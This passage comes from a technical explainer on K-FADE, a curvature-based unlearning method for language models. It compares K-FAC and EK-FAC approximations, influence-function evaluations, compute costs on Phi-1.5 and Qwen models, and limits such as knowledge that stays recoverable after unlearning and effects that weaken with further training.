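| Kronecker form with corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | 51% | 9% |
| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 41% | 39% |

Each cruder approximation of the matrix made the estimates worse, but the size of the curvature error was a poor predictor of how much worse. Ignoring interactions between layers caused little of the curvature error but almost half of the drop in ranking quality. K-FADE also ignores these interactions, and correcting the eigenvalues can't restore them. The drop in ranking quality may be smaller in language models, which have tens of thousands of possible output tokens. Hong and colleagues cite theory for simple networks in which interactions between blocks of weights weaken as the number of possible outputs grows.

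Tuning the step size may also hide some of K-FAC's errors. If K-FAC underestimates all the eigenvalues by the same factor, the step is too long, but a smaller α corrects this, leaving only errors in their relative sizes. Damping would have reduced the effect of errors in small eigenvalues, but Hong and colleagues used none.

*Under the Influence* tested influence functions on language models. It trained models with and without all the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction, and checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for test examples that depended on them. It did the same for facts. The models resembled GPT-2 and had been trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

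K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Using no curvature consistently did worst, and the eigenvalue correction did not clearly help. But even the better methods often failed to find the relevant sentences. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its parts. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while a simple keyword search reached 100%.

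Together, these studies give good reason to use K-FAC instead of a diagonal matrix, but less reason to add the eigenvalue correction. They don't show that a better curvature estimate brings a language model's parameters closer to those of a retrained model, because Hong and colleagues and *Under the Influence* tested rankings of training examples, and McKinney and colleagues compared outputs.

### Computing time

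In the Phi-1.5 test, fitting EK-FAC on the full retained set took about as long as retraining, which meant repeating a short fine-tuning run. K-FAC was faster, as was EK-FAC with only 900 retained examples, with slightly lower quality. SimNPO's ten passes over the forget set would take about as long as the 900-example version.

After fitting the curvature and computing the forget gradient, a developer can try different values of α and λ with little extra computation. Storing the curvature also speeds up later deletion requests, but it becomes less accurate because each deletion changes both the retained set and the parameters.

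The method can handle larger models. On Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the time to fit EK-FAC rose roughly in proportion to model size. The time to compute the eigenvectors grows with the cube of layer width. This step took longer for the model with 7 billion parameters than for the one with 14 billion, because the smaller model has wider feed-forward layers.

### Deletion requests and recoverable knowledge

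McKinney and colleagues exclude the case in which data owners withdraw permission to use their data. K-FADE is designed to keep the model useful while restricting its outputs, whereas a deletion request may require removing information even if the model becomes less useful. The method also has no formal guarantee. Its derivation for retraining assumes a model that is linear in its parameters and fully trained, and the error for a neural network is unknown. The retraining test covered only fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show that K-FADE can approximate the removal of pretraining data.

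A model can also score well on forget quality while the information remains recoverable, as Microsoft Research found in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) present that study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that K-FADE was among those methods.

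Further training weakens the effect of K-FADE, as it did for every method that McKinney and colleagues tested. They therefore don't recommend it as protection for models whose weights are public. A developer who controls the weights can restore part of the effect by storing the difference between the parameters after and before unlearning, and adding it again after each round of training:

θ_new + (θ_unlearned − θ̂)

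This takes almost no computation, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with ELM's or RMU's. It is still an approximation because the stored difference was computed for the old parameters, and the new training may have changed which directions are safe to move in.
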